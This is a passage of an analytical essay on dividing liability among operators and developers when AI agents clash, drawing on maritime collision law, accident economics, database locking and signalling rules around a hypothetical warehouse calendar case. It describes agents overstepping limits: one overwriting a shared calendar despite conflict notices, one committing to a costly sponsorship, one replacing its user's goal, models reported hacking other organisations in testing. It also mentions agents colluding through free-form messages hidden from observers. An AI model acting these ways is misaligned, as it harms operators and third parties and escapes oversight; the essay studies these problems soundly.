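In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the user's agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to the user's goal, so the framework treats the agent roughly like an independent contractor. A user who set only the goal generally wouldn't be liable for the means, but a developer or deployer that had left out spending limits might be liable. A user who had knowingly authorized the agent to make such payments would share the blame.

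If the agent instead replaces the user's goal with one of its own, the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. The paper compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private purposes and the employer stops being liable.

Agent A's refusal to yield served its assigned goal of booking a slot, which makes it closer to the Davos case than to a frolic. The retailer's share would depend on whether it had set or approved the agent's methods. This is a reasonable test for dividing fault between the retailer and the developer, but if it also applied to the haulier's claim, the haulier would have to study the retailer's logs to learn whom to sue.

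The causal graph from *Operational Agency* could organise the same evidence. It has a separate point for each person, company and AI agent, joined by arrows that show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. The weight depends on whether the action the arrow represents gave the agent a harmful goal, how foreseeable the harm was, and whether the action fell short of reasonable care.

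For Agent A, an arrow from the developer might be labelled "released the model despite failed yielding tests" and given a heavy weight, and one from the retailer might be labelled "left out the calendar's rule" and given a moderate weight. No arrow assigns damages to the agent itself, because it can't be liable. The graph makes it harder to overlook someone, but the weights are judgements and don't by themselves convert into percentages.

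### Can people hide behind the agent?

Critics might raise the serious objection that treating the agent as a unit blames software and lets humans escape responsibility. *Operational Agency* describes how an AI's autonomy can shield its user, deployer and developer, since each can say that it neither intended nor foresaw what the system did. Kolt refers to an older name for the problem, the "computer as scapegoat".

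The maritime method avoids much of this because the owner pays for the ship's fault. The retailer therefore can't reduce the haulier's claim by saying that Agent A acted alone. Once it has paid, the retailer also has a strong reason to expose the developer's mistakes, which the haulier might never have found.

Treating the agent as a unit can catch failures that a search for one guilty person would miss. Suppose a tester skipped a check, a manager shortened the trial and an engineer misread an alert, none of which was serious alone. Comité Maritime International says the Convention supposedly allows such "anonymous" or "cumulative" fault to count against the owner, although the claimant must still prove some negligence.

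The method is weaker if the operator has no money. A company could run its agents through a subsidiary with no assets, leaving the victim with nothing to seize, whereas the victim of a collision at sea can seize the ship. A deposit or compulsory insurance would help, and victims should keep the right to sue the developer directly.

The method also doesn't ensure that any individual has to explain what happened, because an insurer may settle the claim. The MASS Code calls for a human master to be responsible for an autonomous ship at all times, even if that person isn't on board. Similarly, each operator could name someone who can stop its agent and must answer questions after an accident.

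The person named to supervise an agent shouldn't automatically take the blame when it causes harm. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the test driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A supervisor who had no alarm and no working stop button could also become a scapegoat.

### The law in December 2026

None of these theories is settled law for AI agents, even after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

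The European Union has the clearest new rules on developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers, including AI developers, liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the retailer and the haulier couldn't use it to recover their business losses.

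A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, presuming a causal link. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Each country's contract and negligence law therefore still largely governs disputes like the dock-slot case.

In the United States, California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, described earlier, applies to both developers and users. Another Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Acting with AI* observes that neither law settles how to divide responsibility for a particular harm. A breach of SB 53 might still be useful evidence against a developer.

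The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

### Dividing the retailer's $980,000

Two different findings about Agent A show how the second stage works. The percentages are illustrative and apply only if no contract changes the result.

Suppose first that the developer told customers in its manual to enter each platform's yielding rules in the agent's instructions, but the retailer's dispatcher forgot to. Replays show that Agent A yields promptly when its instructions include the rules. The retailer is responsible for its employee's mistake and should bear most of the loss. The developer might still bear a tenth, because it could have made the agent stop writing by default when it detected a conflict.

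Now suppose the instruction was there. The developer's own tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored conflict notices, but the developer sold it without a warning. The retailer had tested the agent but had no fallback to block further writes. The developer knew about the danger and could have removed it for every customer, so assigning the developer 80% of the agent's share is reasonable.

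If the developer had sent out a warning and a working fix a month earlier and the retailer had ignored both, most of the loss should return to the retailer. Comité Maritime International suggests that an owner's duty to provide a safe autonomous ship could be continuing, so a ship without the latest updates might count as defective.

| Finding about Agent A | Retailer's part of the 70% | Developer's part of the 70% | Retailer finally bears | Developer pays |
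|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing instruction | 63 points | 7 points | $882,000 | $98,000 |
| Known defect, no warning | 14 points | 56 points | $196,000 | $784,000 |
| Known defect, warning and fix ignored | 56 points | 14 points | $784,000 | $196,000 |

In every row, the haulier pays the retailer a net $60,000 and the customer $60,000. If the adjudicator had given the developer a separate share at the first stage, the haulier's recovery could have depended on a dispute about a manual it had never seen.

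The user is a separate party when they don't work for the operator. If a supplier had borrowed Agent A and told it to keep the slot no matter what, the retailer would still be liable to the haulier. The retailer could then claim part of the money from the supplier, unless the retailer should have prevented users from overriding the calendar's rules. If the retailer can't prove that anyone else was at fault, it bears the whole $980,000.

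Contracts may change this division. Suppose the developer's terms cap its liability to the retailer at $50,000. If the developer knew of a defect and gave no warning, the retailer would recover $50,000 instead of $784,000, and the developer, though most at fault, would bear about 5% of the loss on Agent A's side. Interface notes that companies further down the supply chain often carry an unfair legal burden because they have less bargaining power. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce such a cap if the developer hid a known danger, but an operator would be wise to negotiate a higher cap before deploying the agent.

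The time limit for the retailer's claim against the developer should start when the retailer pays, since it may not know the size of its claim until then. The Convention has a similar rule for ships. A ship that has paid more than its share for a death or injury has one year from the date of payment to recover the excess from the other ship.

### When both agents use the same model

Agent A and Agent B might run on the same developer's model even if their operators are unrelated. A shared model would not make both sides equally at fault, because the agents had different duties. Agent A had to yield, while Agent B was entitled to keep its request in place at first. Their operators may also have given them different instructions and fallbacks. The adjudicator should therefore set the 70/30 split before considering the developer.

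The developer may then owe something on both sides. Suppose the model tends to treat a conflict notice as a temporary error and try again, which helps to explain both Agent A's failure to yield and Agent B's resubmissions. The developer knew this and warned nobody. If it is responsible for 80% of Agent A's share and 50% of Agent B's, the loss divides like this:

| Side | Share of the $1.4 million | Developer pays | Operator bears |
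|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $980,000 | $784,000 | $196,000 |
| Agent B | $420,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Total | $1,400,000 | $994,000 | $406,000 |

On these findings, the developer bears 71% of the whole loss. Agent B was less at fault than Agent A, but the haulier bears slightly more than the retailer because more of Agent A's fault came from the developer.

Failures can be more likely when both agents run on the same model, because if that model handles conflicts badly, the second agent is less able to compensate for the first one's mistake. A developer that sells the same model to many companies can foresee that its customers' agents will meet, so it should test them against each other. If the developer knew about the problem, there is a strong reason to give it a large share of the fault, since one correction could have protected both sides.

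The developer may also hold records from both agents, and it would save money by persuading the tribunal that the operators' instructions caused the failure. An independent expert should therefore run the replays.

One tribunal should hear both claims against the developer together, as *The Barnstable* allowed for a shipowner's claim against charterers. Separate tribunals might disagree about whether the model was defective, and the retailer could then recover $784,000 while the haulier recovered nothing for the same flaw.

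## Choosing between shared fault and other liability rules

Whoever decides the dock-slot case has to apply the rule already in force. A platform drafting its terms, or a legislature drafting a statute, can choose a different rule, including one that isn't based on fault. The choice determines who pays after an accident and influences how carefully companies build their agents and how often they use them.

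In the standard economic model of accidents, one side causes the harm and the other suffers it. *Reconsidering Efficient Tort Rules for Personal Injury* (Arlen, 1990) argued that most accidents in tort law instead come from activities in which people put each other at risk, and that the model needed fundamental revision. Another of Arlen's 1990 articles found that fault rules still work in that setting. According to Kim and Feldman's summary in *Victim or Injurer* (2003), both sides take the right amount of care if each can sue for its own damage and the court sets the standard of care correctly.

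### When both sides can take care

Suppose two agents are about to make conflicting changes to a calendar. An accident would cost operator A 100 and operator B 60. Each operator can take care at a cost of 10, for example by making its agent check the calendar before every write.

| Who takes care | Chance of an accident | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
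| One operator | 20% | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Both | 5% | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The total is lowest when both agents take care. B's care costs 10 and cuts the expected loss by 24 even if A is already careful, so it easily passes the *Carroll Towing* test.

But each operator considers its own costs, which depend on the liability rule. The table below gives each operator's expected cost, including the cost of care, with A's first. The figures for the fault rule are based on the assumption that two careless operators split the loss equally.

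| Rule | Neither careful | Only A careful | Only B careful | Both careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bears its own loss | 50 / 30 | 30 / 12 | 20 / 22 | 15 / 13 |
| Each pays the other's loss | 30 / 50 | 22 / 20 | 12 / 30 | 13 / 15 |
| Proportionate fault | 40 / 40 | 10 / 32 | 32 / 10 | 15 / 13 |

If each operator bears its own loss, A takes care whatever B does. B then faces a cost of 13 with care and 12 without, so it doesn't take care. Most of the benefit of B's care would go to A. The total cost is 42 instead of 28.

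Making each operator pay the other's loss regardless of fault only reverses the problem. B now has 100 at stake and takes care, while A has 60 at stake and doesn't, so the total is again 42. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows that this rule has no effect if the two losses are equal, because each side pays what it receives.

Under the fault rule, both operators take care because it costs less whatever the other does. If the other operator is careful, being careless costs 32 and taking care costs at most 15. If the other operator is careless, a careful operator pays nothing for the accident, so taking care costs 10, compared with 40 for being careless too.

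### What a fault rule needs

This result depends on the tribunal being able to observe how much care each side took and knowing how much to require. Kim and Feldman call it an "exceedingly strong" assumption that courts know the expected losses and set the standard at the efficient level.

Overlooking some breaches does little harm in this example. Suppose the tribunal sometimes misses B's carelessness and leaves each side with its own loss. B will still take care if the tribunal catches more than 5% of B's breaches, because B was close to taking care anyway. But if care cost B 20, which would still be worthwhile, the tribunal would have to catch more than 55%.

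A badly chosen standard can also waste money. Suppose the tribunal requires an extra precaution from B that costs 5 but saves only 1.6, by lowering the chance of an accident from 5% to 4%. B would adopt it anyway, because complying costs B 17.4 in total and falling short costs B 18. If the standard required nothing of B, B would do nothing, and the total cost would go back to 42.

Proportionate fault has another advantage when nobody knows in advance which side an accident will damage. In Kim and Feldman's example, two fishing vessels collide and one sinks. Under a rule they call simple negligence, if both captains were careless, the one whose ship survived pays for the whole loss. A captain who expects to be the victim therefore has little reason to be careful.

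Using the figures above, suppose the whole loss of 160 falls on one side, and each operator is 95% sure that it will be the victim. If the other operator is careless, an operator expects to pay only 4 if it is careless too, compared with 10 if it takes care. Both may then be careless, although they can't both be right about which of them will be the victim. Proportionate fault and equal division prevent this, because an operator's share of the loss doesn't depend on which side was damaged.

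None of these fault rules stops what Kim and Feldman call an "arms race", in which drivers can buy heavier cars so that more of the damage in a collision falls on someone else. By analogy, an operator could build an agent that keeps retrying until every other agent gives up. In Kim and Feldman's model, strict liability with a reduction for the claimant's own fault solves both this problem and the one about unknown victims.

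### Careful agents that act too often

An agent can be careful in every encounter and still enter into too many encounters. Suppose both operators have already paid for their precautions, so that one more booking attempt adds only a 5% chance of an accident, for an expected loss of 8, of which B bears 3. If the attempt is worth 5 to B, B will make it, even though it leaves the two operators together worse off by 3. A fault rule can't prevent this, because B hasn't been careless.

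Economists call this the problem of activity levels, and it may be serious for software, which can make thousands of attempts at almost no cost. In Shavell's model of road traffic, the number of encounters between two vehicles is proportional to the mileage of each, so they meet four times as often if both double their mileage. Two agents that share a calendar could follow a similar pattern.

A tribunal could try to decide how many bookings are reasonable, but it would need to know what each one was worth to the operator. Shavell showed in 1980 that no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for both care and activity, as Wagner recounts in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles*. Shavell called selecting a rule a "choice between the lesser of two evils".

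### Shavell's proposal to pay the state

Shavell's 2020 proposal for autonomous vehicles would address both how carefully they drive and how much they drive. After a collision, each side would bear its own loss and pay the state an amount equal to the other side's loss. If two cars each suffer $25,000 of damage, each side would lose $50,000, the full cost of the accident. The rule could apply to owners or to manufacturers, who would pass their payments on to buyers through a charge per mile.

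In the example, each operator would answer for the full 160:

| What the other operator does | Cost of taking care | Cost of not taking care |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 18 | 32 |
| Doesn't take care | 42 | 80 |

Both operators therefore take care. B also gives up the extra booking attempt, because it now costs B 8 and is worth only 5.

The operators together expect to pay 36, although the total cost is 28. The other 8 goes to the state. Shavell explains that this doesn't make strangers too cautious, because each decides separately and should take the whole loss into account. If they decided together, they would spend too much on safety. The rule therefore shouldn't apply when both agents belong to the same operator.

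The main attraction of strict manufacturer liability is that nobody has to judge fault. A court can't easily work out how a vehicle should communicate with others, or whether its sensors should detect black ice. A manufacturer that must pay for the whole loss has a reason to make every worthwhile improvement, including ones no court would have thought of.

But victims receive nothing from whoever harmed them. Shavell would have them insure against their own losses, and insurance costs less to run than lawsuits. In the dock-slot case, few businesses would accept as fair that the haulier must bear its $300,000 loss and pay the state $900,000, even if Agent B had behaved perfectly.

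The retailer and the haulier also have a strong reason to hide the accident, because together they would save $1.2 million by saying nothing. Shavell thinks the rule can work for autonomous vehicles because electronic systems will record their movements, but doubts that it would suit most other accidents. Agents that use a shared calendar with complete logs could leave an adequate record, but agents that deal with each other by private message probably wouldn't.

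Wagner calls payment to the state "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. The economists Finsinger and Pauly had already proposed the idea, as "double liability", in 1990. Wagner notes that if the idea is right, liability law has been developing in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

The calculation also leaves out some costs and benefits. If A has to spend 10 on care in every encounter, B's payment to the state doesn't cover that. Herbosch points out that some AI systems mostly benefit people other than those who would be liable. Making their operators pay for all the harm could discourage useful activity.

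A platform could adopt a version of the rule by collecting the payments itself. It shouldn't keep the money, because it would then profit from accidents. It could return the money to all users in equal amounts, whether or not their agents had been in an accident.

### The debate over autonomous ships

Maritime law already imposes strict liability for some kinds of harm. Comité Maritime International lists pollution, wreck removal, and death or injury to passengers, for which victims can claim up to a maximum amount without proving negligence. Collisions between ships aren't on that list, and the MASS Code does not address liability, according to Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026).

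The strongest reason for changing the collision rule is that victims might go unpaid because nobody could prove fault. The Comité Maritime International starts from the principle that autonomous ships shouldn't leave victims worse off than crewed ships do.

Carey sets out five arguments that the maritime lawyer Bariş Soyer makes for strict liability. Two concern how hard it is to prove fault in complex, self-learning software. Soyer also argues that courts will struggle to find fault in a decision that reflects the designer's ethical values, and that the public may accept autonomous ships more readily if compensation is certain. The last is that tort law reflects the policy choices of its time.

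In *Tortious Liability for Autonomous Marine Vehicles Collisions*, Mwakisoma and Ma propose holding manufacturers, operators and owners liable regardless of fault. That would be a large change for manufacturers, which, unlike shipowners, generally have no right to cap their liability.

Some participants in CMI's sub-group on autonomous ships suggested that an owner who profits from running a ship without a crew should accept more liability, particularly if a crew would have prevented the collision. Others replied that these ships are very expensive and that a shortage of seafarers may force owners to use them. They also thought it unfair to make an autonomous ship's owner pay when a crewed ship was at fault.

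Another objection was that strict liability would punish owners for investing in modern technology. In the example, suppose A's owner replaces a crewed ship with an autonomous one, and the chance of a collision falls from 5% to 4%. The expected loss to both sides falls from 8 to 6.4. Under a fault rule, A's own expected loss falls from 5 to 4. But if only autonomous ships are strictly liable, A's owner has to cover the entire loss, so switching to the safer ship raises the owner's expected bill from 5 to 6.4.

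Strict liability on one side also weakens the other side's incentive to take care. If A pays for everything, B has no reason to spend 10 on care. If A can refuse compensation when B was careless, B does have a reason, because its own expected loss without care is 12. The sub-group likewise thought a reduction for the claimant's own fault could soften the effect of strict liability. B would still pay nothing for accidents in which it was careful, so the rule works best when A's activity matters much more than B's.

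If two autonomous ships collide and both are strictly liable, each side pays the other's loss, which is the same problem as in the first example. The case for strict liability is therefore better when an autonomous ship hits a crewed one, but that is also when the complaint about punishing new technology is most serious. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise for AI in general, with strict liability for some harms but lighter rules for technology that is demonstrably safer.

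A country that has joined the 1910 Convention couldn't simply adopt strict liability for collisions. CMI's sub-group thought strict liability would conflict with the Convention, even if damages were reduced for the claimant's fault. If countries wanted to change the Convention, participants preferred an optional protocol to a new treaty, which would require countries to leave the old one.

### Insurance without fault

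Under no-fault insurance, the retailer, the haulier and the customer would each claim on their own policy, and nobody would investigate the agents. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* cites workers' compensation as a precedent. That system has flaws, but nobody shows much desire to return to lawsuits over workplace accidents.

*Law Proofing the Future* considers private insurance more efficient than no-fault liability for unexpected losses from AI. Insurers charge more than the losses they expect to cover, so it matters who can insure most cheaply. Franzoni (2026) finds it plausible that victims can insure at a lower cost than injurers. In Franzoni's model, this cost difference is a reason to award victims less than full compensation under strict liability.

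Separate policies don't give B enough reason to take care, however. Even if B's insurer could see whether B was careful, B's care would reduce the insurer's expected payments by only 9, less than the 10 that care costs B. A single insurer covering both operators would save 24 from B's care, so it could offer B a discount large enough to make care worthwhile. It could also charge for each booking attempt to discourage excessive use.

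The insurer would still have to judge how careful each operator was, but it could inspect agents in advance and study thousands of encounters, whereas a tribunal usually sees only one. However, Weil and colleagues warn that if many applications depend on one model, they may all suffer from its failure, so a single fault could affect many of the insurer's customers at once.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes compulsory insurance for AI agents. The insurer would pay first and recover the money later, as under the British law on self-driving vehicles. It could claim against whoever was liable, which may reopen the dispute about fault, or against cryptocurrency that the agent had deposited, which would cover the claim only up to the size of the deposit.

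### Rules in a platform's contract

A platform can put any of these rules in its terms of use, or make up its own. It can also punish a breach before anyone suffers a loss. In the example, B skips care because doing so saves it 1. If the platform caught every failure to check the calendar, a charge of 2 per failure would be enough to deter B. If it caught only one in ten, the charge would have to be more than 10.

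Small charges like these avoid long hearings, but they work best for rules that software can check. A platform can easily detect that Agent A kept writing after a conflict notice, but would have much more trouble detecting that an agent had misunderstood a message.

A contract also doesn't bind outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a stranger harmed by several agents has to rely on the general law, and that the UK taskforce has left open how an agreed division of liability would interact with that law. In the dock-slot case, the platform's terms could settle liability between the retailer and the haulier, but the customer could still sue. The platform may be tempted to write terms that favour its largest users or excuse its own mistakes, so a legislature might want to set minimum protections.

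### Which rule suits which encounter?

The best liability rule depends mainly on the size of the losses, the quality of the evidence and whether both sides can take precautions.

| Type of encounter | Rule that looks best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large losses between two companies' agents, with good logs and clear rules | Proportionate fault | Both sides have reason to take care, and victims get compensation |
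| Frequent small conflicts on one platform | Fixed charges for breaches, with each side bearing its own loss | A hearing would cost more than the loss |
| Very frequent encounters between similar agents, all of them recorded | Payments to a common fund | Careful agents may still act too often |
| An AI agent harms a person or company that has no agent | Strict liability, reduced for the claimant's own fault | The agent's operator controls most of the risk |
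| Accidents that reasonable care would not prevent | Insurance | Finding fault would be expensive and usually pointless |

Missing evidence strengthens the case for strict liability. *Acting with AI*, which generally defends fault-based liability, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when records of how people and agents interacted are unavailable. That argument is weaker when a tribunal can draw inferences against an operator that withholds its logs.

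A possible alternative to proportionate fault, proposed in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018), is to divide liability by how much each side's actions raised the chance of an accident, without asking who was to blame. The Shapley value is one way to measure each side's contribution. Because this approach leaves out any duty to yield, it would suit a platform with no clear rule about who gives way.

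Proportionate fault suits the dock-slot case, but the platform could add a small fixed charge for every conflict notice that an agent ignores. The retailer would then have paid for Agent A's earlier failures to yield and might have fixed the agent before the $1.4 million loss.

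## Writing rules of the road for software agents

A platform can fault an agent for failing to yield only if its rules specify which agent had to yield. Software agents have no equivalent of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so platforms and developers have to write their own. Shipping and databases both have tested rules they could adapt, but applying either set to agents from different companies is reasoning by analogy.

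### Why the agents need different roles

Suppose two agents want the same calendar slot. If both hold, they damage the calendar. If only one yields, it has a short delay and the other loses nothing. If both yield, the slot stays empty while they decide what to do next. The table lists Agent A's loss first.

| | Agent B holds | Agent B yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A holds | 10 / 10 | 0 / 1 |
| Agent A yields | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

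Without a rule, the agents have no way to decide which of them should yield. Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent holds. Holding then costs $10p$ on average, and yielding costs $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. If both agents use the same strategy, the only equilibrium (a point where neither gains by changing) is where these costs are equal:

$$10p = 2 - p, \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{11}.$$

Each agent then loses 20/11, or about 1.8, per encounter. Both hold in only 3% of encounters. Most of the average loss comes from the 67% in which both yield and waste the slot, so making agents more polite is no substitute for a rule.

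If a rule requires one agent to hold and the other to yield, the average loss falls to 0.5. Neither gains by disobeying, because the one required to yield would lose 10 instead of 1 if it held, and the one required to hold would lose 2 instead of nothing if it yielded. A coin toss that both could see would work equally well. The economist Robert Aumann described such arrangements, called correlated equilibria, in 1974. Each player receives a recommended action based on a shared signal, and nobody does better by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow theirs.

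The agents have to read the signal the same way. If each independently misreads its role in 5% of encounters, the average loss doubles to about 1.0. If errors exceed about 10%, an agent told to hold would do better to yield, because holding is worthwhile only if the other agent yields at least nine times out of eleven. Priority should therefore depend on a fact that both agents can read reliably, even if it isn't the fairest one.

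Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, complained that debates about the ship rules set personal experience against very general mathematics, with no agreed way to judge between them. Cannell wanted the criteria for a successful rule of the road to be stated formally. For software agents, those criteria should at least require that a rule give the agents different roles and a shared way to work out which agent has which role.

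### What counts as an encounter

Crews can recognise a risk of collision from another ship's steady bearing. Software agents need a test based on their actions, and database engineers already have one. According to *Two Phase Locking*, a textbook chapter on keeping simultaneous database tasks from interfering, two operations on the same item conflict if they don't commute, meaning their order can change the result. Two agents therefore conflict if they assign different lorries to one slot, but not if they each add ten pallets to a stock count, because the total is the same in either order.

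The designer also has to decide how large an "item" is. If it is a whole day, an agent booking 09:00 and one booking 16:00 will have an unnecessary encounter. Google's Spanner database treats a single table cell as an item, so two tasks can change different columns of the same row at once (Gupta, 2022, *Understanding transactional locking in Cloud Spanner*). For the warehouse calendar, one loading door for one hour would be about right.

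When items are small, an agent planning something large, such as closing the dock for a day's repairs, would have to check every slot. Databases solve this with intention locks. Before a task changes a record, it marks the file that contains the record, so a task that needs the whole file can check for that mark instead of checking every record. Likewise, an agent about to book the 15:00 slot could first mark that day on the calendar. Two booking agents could both mark the day, since they may want different slots, but the repair agent would find the conflict as soon as it checked the day.

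### Which fact sets priority

| Fact | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | The calendar records it, and it ranks every request | It ignores how much each side loses by waiting |
| Reversibility | It spares an agent that can no longer go back | It rewards agents that commit themselves too soon |
| Cost of stopping | The agent that can stop more cheaply yields | Only the operator knows the cost, and it has reason to exaggerate |
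| Type of task | The platform can often check it against documents | It leaves ties within each type |

If all agents are honest about how much they would lose by stopping, the most efficient rule is for the one that would lose less to yield. Suppose Agent A loses 1 unit by yielding and Agent B loses 5. If arrival order makes each of them yield half the time, the average loss is 3 units per encounter. If Agent A always yields, the loss is 1 unit per encounter.

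A platform could discourage exaggeration by selling priority. Each agent states how much it would lose by yielding, and the agent with the higher figure gets priority but pays the platform the other's figure. Suppose Agent A would lose 1 by yielding and Agent B would lose 5. If both report truthfully, Agent B gets priority and pays 1. If Agent A claimed a loss of 6, it would get priority but pay 5 to avoid a loss of 1. This is a second-price auction, and it works only if the agents don't collude and the platform doesn't profit by provoking conflicts.

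For most calendars, arrival time is the better default, with a short list of exceptions that the platform can verify, such as medicines or a lorry already at the gate. The designer still has to define arrival. Spanner counts a task's age from its first read, query or commit, not from when it opens. In one of Gupta's examples, a task that opened first loses priority to one that acted first. A calendar could count from the first request that includes a real load and a delivery address, so that an agent gains nothing by opening an empty booking early.

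### A working precedent from databases

Databases have used locks for decades to decide which task goes first. A task locks each item it uses, and other tasks that need the item have to wait. Two tasks can deadlock, each waiting forever for the other, if one has locked the loading door and needs the forklift while the other has locked the forklift and needs the door.

Two schemes from 1978, wait-die and wound-wait, prevent deadlocks by giving each task a timestamp. DevPath's *Spanner operations* credits wound-wait to a paper by Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis.

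| Situation | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| An older task wants what a younger one has | The older task waits | The younger task stops and gives it up |
| A younger task wants what an older one has | The younger task stops and tries again | The younger task waits |

Under wait-die, tasks wait only for younger tasks. If a group of tasks were waiting in a circle, each would be younger than the one before, so the first would have to be younger than itself. No circle can therefore form, however many tasks there are. Under wound-wait, tasks wait only for older tasks, so the same argument works in reverse. The ships' starboard rule does not prevent circles, so three ships can each have to give way to the next.

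A task that stops has to keep its original timestamp when it restarts. *Two Phase Locking* shows how tasks that get new timestamps can keep forcing each other to restart forever, a failure called livelock. Suppose the higher timestamp has priority and every restart brings a new, higher one. Task 1 loses to task 2 and restarts as task 3. It now outranks task 2, which loses and restarts as task 4. If tasks keep their timestamps and the older one has priority, every task that survives long enough becomes the oldest one running, and neither scheme ever stops the oldest.

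This gives an engineering reason to treat Agent B's resubmissions as the same request. It also suggests that Agent A should keep its timestamp if it yields and asks for a different slot. Otherwise, yielding would send Agent A to the back of the queue, and its operator would have a reason to build an agent that refuses to yield.

Timestamps don't need perfectly matched clocks. Each computer can combine its own counter with a unique number that breaks ties. All the computers then get the same order of events, though it may not be the true order.

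The precedent differs from the dock-slot case because a database stops a task instead of relying on it to yield. Google Cloud's *Transactions overview* lists tasks stopped under wound-wait as a possible source of slow performance in Spanner. A calendar that enforced either scheme would have blocked Agent A's conflicting change and prevented the $1.4 million loss. A platform should enforce priority where it can and leave rules of conduct to cover what it can't control, such as a lorry on the road or a promise to a customer.

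Stopping a task also does little harm in a database. Spanner holds back a task's changes until the task commits, so it can discard them if the task stops. An agent that has sent out a lorry can't undo the journey. Wait-die suits such agents better because once a task has everything it needs, it won't have to stop for an older one. An agent should therefore reserve the slot, the door and the forklift before it does anything it can't undo.

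### When the stand-on agent should act

Much of the research on ship collisions neglects the stand-on ship. Du et al. observe that most of the strategies they discuss either take only the give-way ship's point of view or don't distinguish the two roles. They add that a stand-on ship must identify the stage of the encounter before it can act properly.

A ship's crew can estimate how many minutes remain before the closest approach, but an agent usually can't predict when a calendar will fail. The rules should therefore set a time limit that starts at the conflict notice. If the platform's records show that almost all withdrawals take less than 20 seconds, and slower agents need another 20 seconds to choose an action, a 60-second limit leaves some margin.

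| Time after the notice | Give-way agent | Stand-on agent |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Stops writing, acknowledges the notice and begins to withdraw | Leaves its request as it is, without resubmitting |
| 30 seconds | Should be withdrawing | If it has seen no acknowledgement, sends a doubt signal and may release the slot |
| 60 seconds | Must have withdrawn | If the conflict remains, must stop writing and call a person |

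In the dock-slot case, Agent B would have sent its doubt signal at 14:00:30 and stopped at 14:01, five minutes before the corruption. That would have greatly reduced the risk of corruption but not eliminated it, since Agent A's conduct alone corrupted the calendar in 10 of 100 replays. If the platform can freeze a slot, it should also do so at 60 seconds.

The two agents' emergency actions should differ for the same reason their roles do. If both move to the next free slot, they may clash again there. It is safer for the stand-on agent to keep its slot and stop writing, or to release the slot without taking another, while the give-way agent looks for a new one.

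Sometimes neither agent knows which has priority. If both then act as if they came second, they avoid the loss of 10 but may keep giving way to each other. They can break the tie by comparing unique agent numbers. To stop the same agent from winning every time, they could use a very simple form of Aumann's coin toss, in which the lower number wins on even dates and the higher on odd dates, according to the calendar's clock.

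An agent may also be unable to identify the other party, which could be a person typing in the calendar. It should then assume the other party won't yield or understand its signals, so it should stop and ask the platform.

An agent shouldn't assume that no other agents are present just because it detects none. A register of active agents would have gaps similar to those in the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which most commercial ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Some small craft don't carry AIS, and masters can switch it off. The U.S. Coast Guard has also warned that a ship's own radio transmissions can delay or block AIS messages without the display showing that anything is missing.

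### Signals that other agents can believe

Four signals cover most of what agents in an encounter need to tell each other. Each is more credible if the platform attaches a consequence to it.

| Signal | Contents | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The slot, the planned action and the task's original timestamp | Shows the signal to agents working on the same day |
| Change of plan | The old request and the new one | Releases the old slot at once |
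| Doubt | The conflict's number and what the sender expected to happen | Alerts both operators and stops both agents writing to the slot until the conflict ends |
| Unable to manoeuvre | What the agent can no longer do | Suspends its access and tells the other agents to keep clear |

In the coordination game, each agent wants the other to believe it will hold, so both have reason to announce that they will, and the announcements carry no information. A change-of-plan signal is informative because the sender loses its old slot.

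Consequences can also deter false signals. An agent might make everyone else yield by falsely claiming that it can't manoeuvre. If the platform suspends any agent that makes this claim until its operator has checked it, an agent that has truly lost its tools gives up nothing, but a lying agent can no longer book. Similarly, a false doubt signal freezes the sender as well as its rival.

The platform should authenticate every signal and record it with its own timestamp, so that an operator can't later deny that its agent sent one. Signals should use fixed fields instead of free text, because yielding is a narrow enough subject not to need free-form messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues accept that agents need such messages for general tasks, but warn that they can hide collusion even from an observer who reads all of them.

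### What went wrong when ships agreed by radio

Letting two capable agents negotiate whatever suits them may work badly, as it sometimes has for ships negotiating by radio. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), British guidance for mariners, describes a significant number of collisions in which at least one ship had been using the radio to try to avoid the other. It quotes a judge who said in 1995 that any attempt to agree by radio how to pass was "fraught with the danger of misunderstanding".

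In a case published in 2002, a ship in fog called another and proposed that they pass port to port, and the other ship acknowledged the call. The caller, whose English was poor, had meant starboard to starboard. Neither ship properly monitored what the other did next, and they collided.

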